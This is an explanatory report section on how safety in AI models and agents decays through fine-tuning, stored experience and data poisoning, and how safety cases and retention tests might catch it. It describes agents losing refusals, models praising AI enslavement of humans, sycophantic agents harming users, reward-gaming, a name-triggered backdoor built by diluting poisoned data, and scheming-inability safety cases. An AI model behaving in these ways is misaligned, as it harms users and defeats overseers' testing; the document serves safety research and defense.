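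The loss was easier to see in a third system, which learned to operate a computer by practicing the steps it had failed at. The original agent refused harmful instructions and avoided clicking on phishing sites, but after training it carried out the instructions and no longer avoided the sites.

Training a model on a narrow subject can also change its behavior on unrelated ones. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice, and it did so about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions. Harmless data can also change behavior this broadly. Betley's team later trained GPT-4.1 on 208 outdated names of American birds, and the model then answered other questions as if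 it were the 19th century.

This is a problem for anyone who chooses tests based on an update's topic. An engineer who has added bird names would probably retest questions about birds. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) also describes work by Dubiński and others on the usual remedies for such broad misbehavior, which include mixing in harmless data and further training on good examples. The remedies suppressed the misbehavior on ordinary prompts, but it came back when a prompt resembled the original training data. A model treated this way would therefore pass a test made up of ordinary questions and still misbehave on prompts that resemble that data.

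### Agents that become less safe with experience

An agent can also become less safe while its weights stay frozen. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmless tasks on websites and in a simulated household. After each task, the software stored a short lesson, and on later tasks it retrieved the three most relevant lessons. The researchers then gave the agents harmful requests and counted how many they carried out.

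With lessons collected in advance, the rate of harmful actions rose for all seven models on all three sets of tests. Some of the increases were small. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, for example, rose from 17% to 23% on 100 web tasks, which could be due to chance. But it is much harder to explain increases in all 21 comparisons by chance.

Longer prompts can also make models behave worse, so Zhao and colleagues ran a control that replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests carried out in the version of the experiment where agents kept adding lessons as they worked.

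| Model | Web: before | Web: with lessons | Web: same length, no lessons | Household: before | Household: with lessons | Household: same length, no lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37 | 51 | 38 | 21.2 | 27.9 | 23.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 | 22 | 17 | 30.1 | 36.8 | 26.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 | 64 | 49 | 24.5 | 32.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 | 51 | 41 | 25.3 | 27.9 | 22.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 | 79 | 68 | 15.6 | 24.5 | 16.0 |

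The control stayed close to the original rate, so the content of the lessons caused the effect. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be less affected, but the effect appeared in both weak and strong models.

The lessons describe how to complete tasks, but none describes when to stop. The researchers read through cases in which a lesson had turned a safe response into an unsafe one. Often the lesson was a generic routine, such as opening something and placing an object inside. Other lessons, such as how to light something in a kitchen, were harmless where the agent learned them but dangerous in the new situation. Retrieving more lessons at a time made the agents even less safe.

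In a third group of cases, the lesson mostly helped the agent format its output correctly, so that it could finish a harmful task it would previously have failed. This group made up 39% of the cases examined for Claude in the household tests and 5% of those for GPT-4o on the web. Those agents had become more competent without necessarily becoming more willing to do harm. A certifier should distinguish between the two, because an agent that is safe only because it fails at harmful tasks will become less safe as it learns to complete them.

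Shao and colleagues found a larger drop in refusals in a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B. The agent worked through a set of real software bugs three times and summarized the strategies it had used. With those summaries in its prompt, its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. The share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter, and a more capable agent might have succeeded in some of those.

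An agent can also learn from its memory to please people against their own interests. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an agent that saves the episodes that earned good feedback and retrieves them in similar cases. If customers who got refunds left the best ratings, the agent may start to offer refunds that nobody asked for. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 such histories in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated what had earned good feedback, against the interests of the user or the business. In one medical case, the agent responded to a gunshot victim with reassurance and advice on deep breathing. The histories were written to elicit this behavior, so 60% is not an estimate of how often it happens in real use.

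In the same study, agents created and reused tools with possible security flaws in over 76% of cases. They also failed to recognize and reject malicious tools from the internet about 93% of the time. Ordinary software review can catch many of these flaws if it covers the code that agents write for themselves.

### Poison that works only when diluted

Companies that retrain on user data have to assume that some of it is malicious. Clarke and colleagues found a way that the natural defense, checking each batch before using it, can fail.

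Researchers told a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The 5,000 resulting lists contained no German, and a fresh copy of the model trained on them still answered in English. But when the researchers added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users, the newly trained copy answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Adding clean data had turned harmless-looking examples into a backdoor, a hidden behavior that a particular word or feature sets off.

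More training was not the cause, because the same number of steps on the 5,000 lists alone produced no German. Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple statistical model. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears together with the number task, so the training can't tell which of the two goes with German. It mostly settles on the task, which has no effect in ordinary conversation. The clean lists show the same task without German, and that leaves the name. The share of the trait that carries over to ordinary conversation is then

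L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q measures how similar the two kinds are, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the name. With the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data. It rises to 37% with 1,000 clean examples and to 76% with 100,000. If the added data is unrelated (q = 0), L stays at 3%. In the experiment, too, adding only general instruction data produced no German.

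German is harmless, but the effect also occurred with worse traits. In one test, the poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming its grading criteria under a special instruction that invited this. A model trained only on these examples gave harmful or hostile answers to 6.7% of general questions when that instruction was present, not much more than the 4.3% before this training. When four-fifths of the training examples were clean, the rate was 15.7% under that instruction but stayed at 4.5% under a normal one.

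Suppose a company adds a new kind of task to its assistant, and an attacker supplies the first 5,000 examples. The company retrains, tests the result, finds nothing wrong and keeps the data. Over the next few months, honest users supply 100,000 similar examples, and the company retrains on everything. The attacker's backdoor appears after this second update, even though every new example in it was clean. A gate would catch the backdoor only if its tests included the trigger. If someone noticed the fault, rolling back the latest batch would remove it, and investigators would blame the honest users' data while the attacker's examples stayed in the store.

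The main experiments did not test this scenario directly, because they mixed poisoned and clean data in a single training run. The result might differ if a system trained on the poisoned batch first and the clean one later, without replay. But many retraining schemes mix old data with new to prevent forgetting. The experiments also used small models and purpose-built data, and Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at all.

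One possible defense is to remove whatever marks each example's source before mixing the data. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German answers disappeared in all nine settings they tried. Names are easy to remove if someone knows to look for them, but a writing style shared by one group of users would be much harder to find.

### Safety cases and the versions they cover

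Developers of the most capable ("frontier") models have started to write assurance cases, which they call safety cases. Google DeepMind published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, arguing that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that a model would need both the stealth of a highly skilled human and situational awareness, a working knowledge of what it is and where it is running, to do this. Tests on stand-in tasks suggested that Gemini lacked these abilities.

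The safety case depends on the model being unable to do something, so it fails if the model learns to do it. Forgetting is the threat to a case based on refusals, which fails when a system loses a skill. L2M's researchers wanted high forward transfer, which means that learning one task helps with later ones. Forward transfer is a hazard in a safety case like DeepMind's, because practice in planning or debugging might also make a model better at hiding what it does.

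DeepMind expected its safety case to hold for "immediate successors" of the model over about four months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett and colleagues, 2026), six outside reviewers object that this limit is informal and has no measurable definition. They warn that results for one version do not transfer to later ones unless the developer controls changes and repeats the tests. They also warn that developers update frontier models continually between major releases. They recommend stating which model versions, uses and levels of ability the case covers, and which events require a new assessment.

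A time limit can be reasonable if there is enough margin. DeepMind sets alert levels below the level of ability it considers dangerous, so that a model under the alert level should stay safe until the next round of tests. If the alert level is 40, the danger level is 60, and ability grows by at most four points a month, a model could gain up to 16 points in four months, which is within the 20-point margin. At six points a month, it could gain 24 and pass the danger level. Nobody has a dependable figure for that rate, and the reviewers point out that the developer is working to increase it, because planning and understanding other minds also make the product better.

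According to Barrett and colleagues, the tests also covered only one of the deployed system's eleven components, the language model itself. The others include memory, tools, monitors and human reviewers. Most of the tests for situational awareness took place within a single session. An agent with memory could gather facts about its surroundings over many sessions, each revealing little, and develop an awareness that the tests would have missed. The safety argument could then no longer hold, even without a new version.

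The reviewers held the case to the standard of a real deployment decision, although they could not establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. They had little contact with the company, and they praise its openness. Their review took three months, with each person working about one day a week, so a case valid for four months would have had only one month left when the review ended.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a paper from the University of York, argues that most work on frontier safety cases focuses on whether a finished model is safe to release. In older safety-critical industries such as aerospace and nuclear power, a safety case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired. An aircraft engine is judged acceptable because of decisions made throughout its development, and testing is one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues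 acknowledge that some frontier work mentions monitoring after release, but they find this coverage thin.

Their model suits learning systems better, since the case would change along with the system. The case would also need a fixed baseline. Lee and colleagues note that AI developers often lack an agreed right answer and instead argue that their system is no worse than some baseline. If that baseline is always the previous version, small losses can add up, as they can in an update gate.

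### Retention tests for safety behavior

L2M's basic procedure carries over well to language models and agents. A tester can freeze the system, score it on a fixed set of harmful requests, let it learn, and score it again. Shao and colleagues came close to doing this when they measured every ten steps, and Zhao and colleagues did something similar every 20 steps in the household. In L2M's terms, the coding agent's refusals had a performance maintenance of 54.4 − 99.4 = −45 and a backward transfer of 0.55. HRL's unprotected learner lost about 34 points in the grid worlds. The scales differ, so the comparison is rough, but the agent's loss would have counted as severe forgetting in any of L2M's tests.

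The two studies also suggest when to test. Under self-training, safety declined steadily throughout the run. With stored lessons, it dropped sharply at the start and then stayed low, declining further in runs of more than 800 steps. A tester who waited a month to check an agent with memory might be too late to catch most of the harm.

L2M's measures need some changes for this use. Agents get no refusal training after release, so performance maintenance should use the score at approval as its baseline. The test set should also pair each harmful request with a similar harmless one, and a drop in performance on either kind should count as a loss, because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise score perfectly. Zhao and colleagues saw a milder form of this problem. When they let agents also store lessons from requests the agents had refused, the agents carried out fewer harmful requests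 but began to refuse harmless ones.

Existing tests of lifelong learning in agents don't do this. LifelongAgentBench, from Zheng and colleagues, awards one point for completing a task and zero for anything else. A tester could insert harmful requests into its task sequence and reverse the scoring for them. Zheng and colleagues also improved results by splitting an agent's past successes into groups and taking a vote among the answers the agent gave using each group. Voting might limit the influence of one bad memory, but it would probably do little against lessons that all push the agent toward acting.

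Sampling whole lifetimes may be more practical for language agents than for cars, because simulating a user costs little. In one experiment, Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. They used only ten test requests, however, and even ten safe answers would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26%. A company could simulate 3,000 different users, let each build up months of memory, and then run the full set of paired requests on every one. If no history led to a harmful action, the company could be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.1% of similar histories would. This result might not extend to real customers, because one language model playing 3,000 customers may be less varied than 3,000 people.

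Update gates also apply to agents with memory, if the memory counts as part of the version. A person can read and delete memories, which is an advantage over weights. But reading them one at a time is a poor check, because Zhao and colleagues' agents became less safe from lessons learned only on harmless tasks. The gate has to test the agent with its whole memory in place, and with different parts of it retrieved.

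Runtime guards work where the harm is an action that software can recognize. A customer service agent that has learned to give refunds can't do much damage if any refund over $50 needs a person's approval, whatever its memory contains. No such limit would have stopped GPT-4o's flattery, because a guard would have had to judge whether each compliment was deserved.
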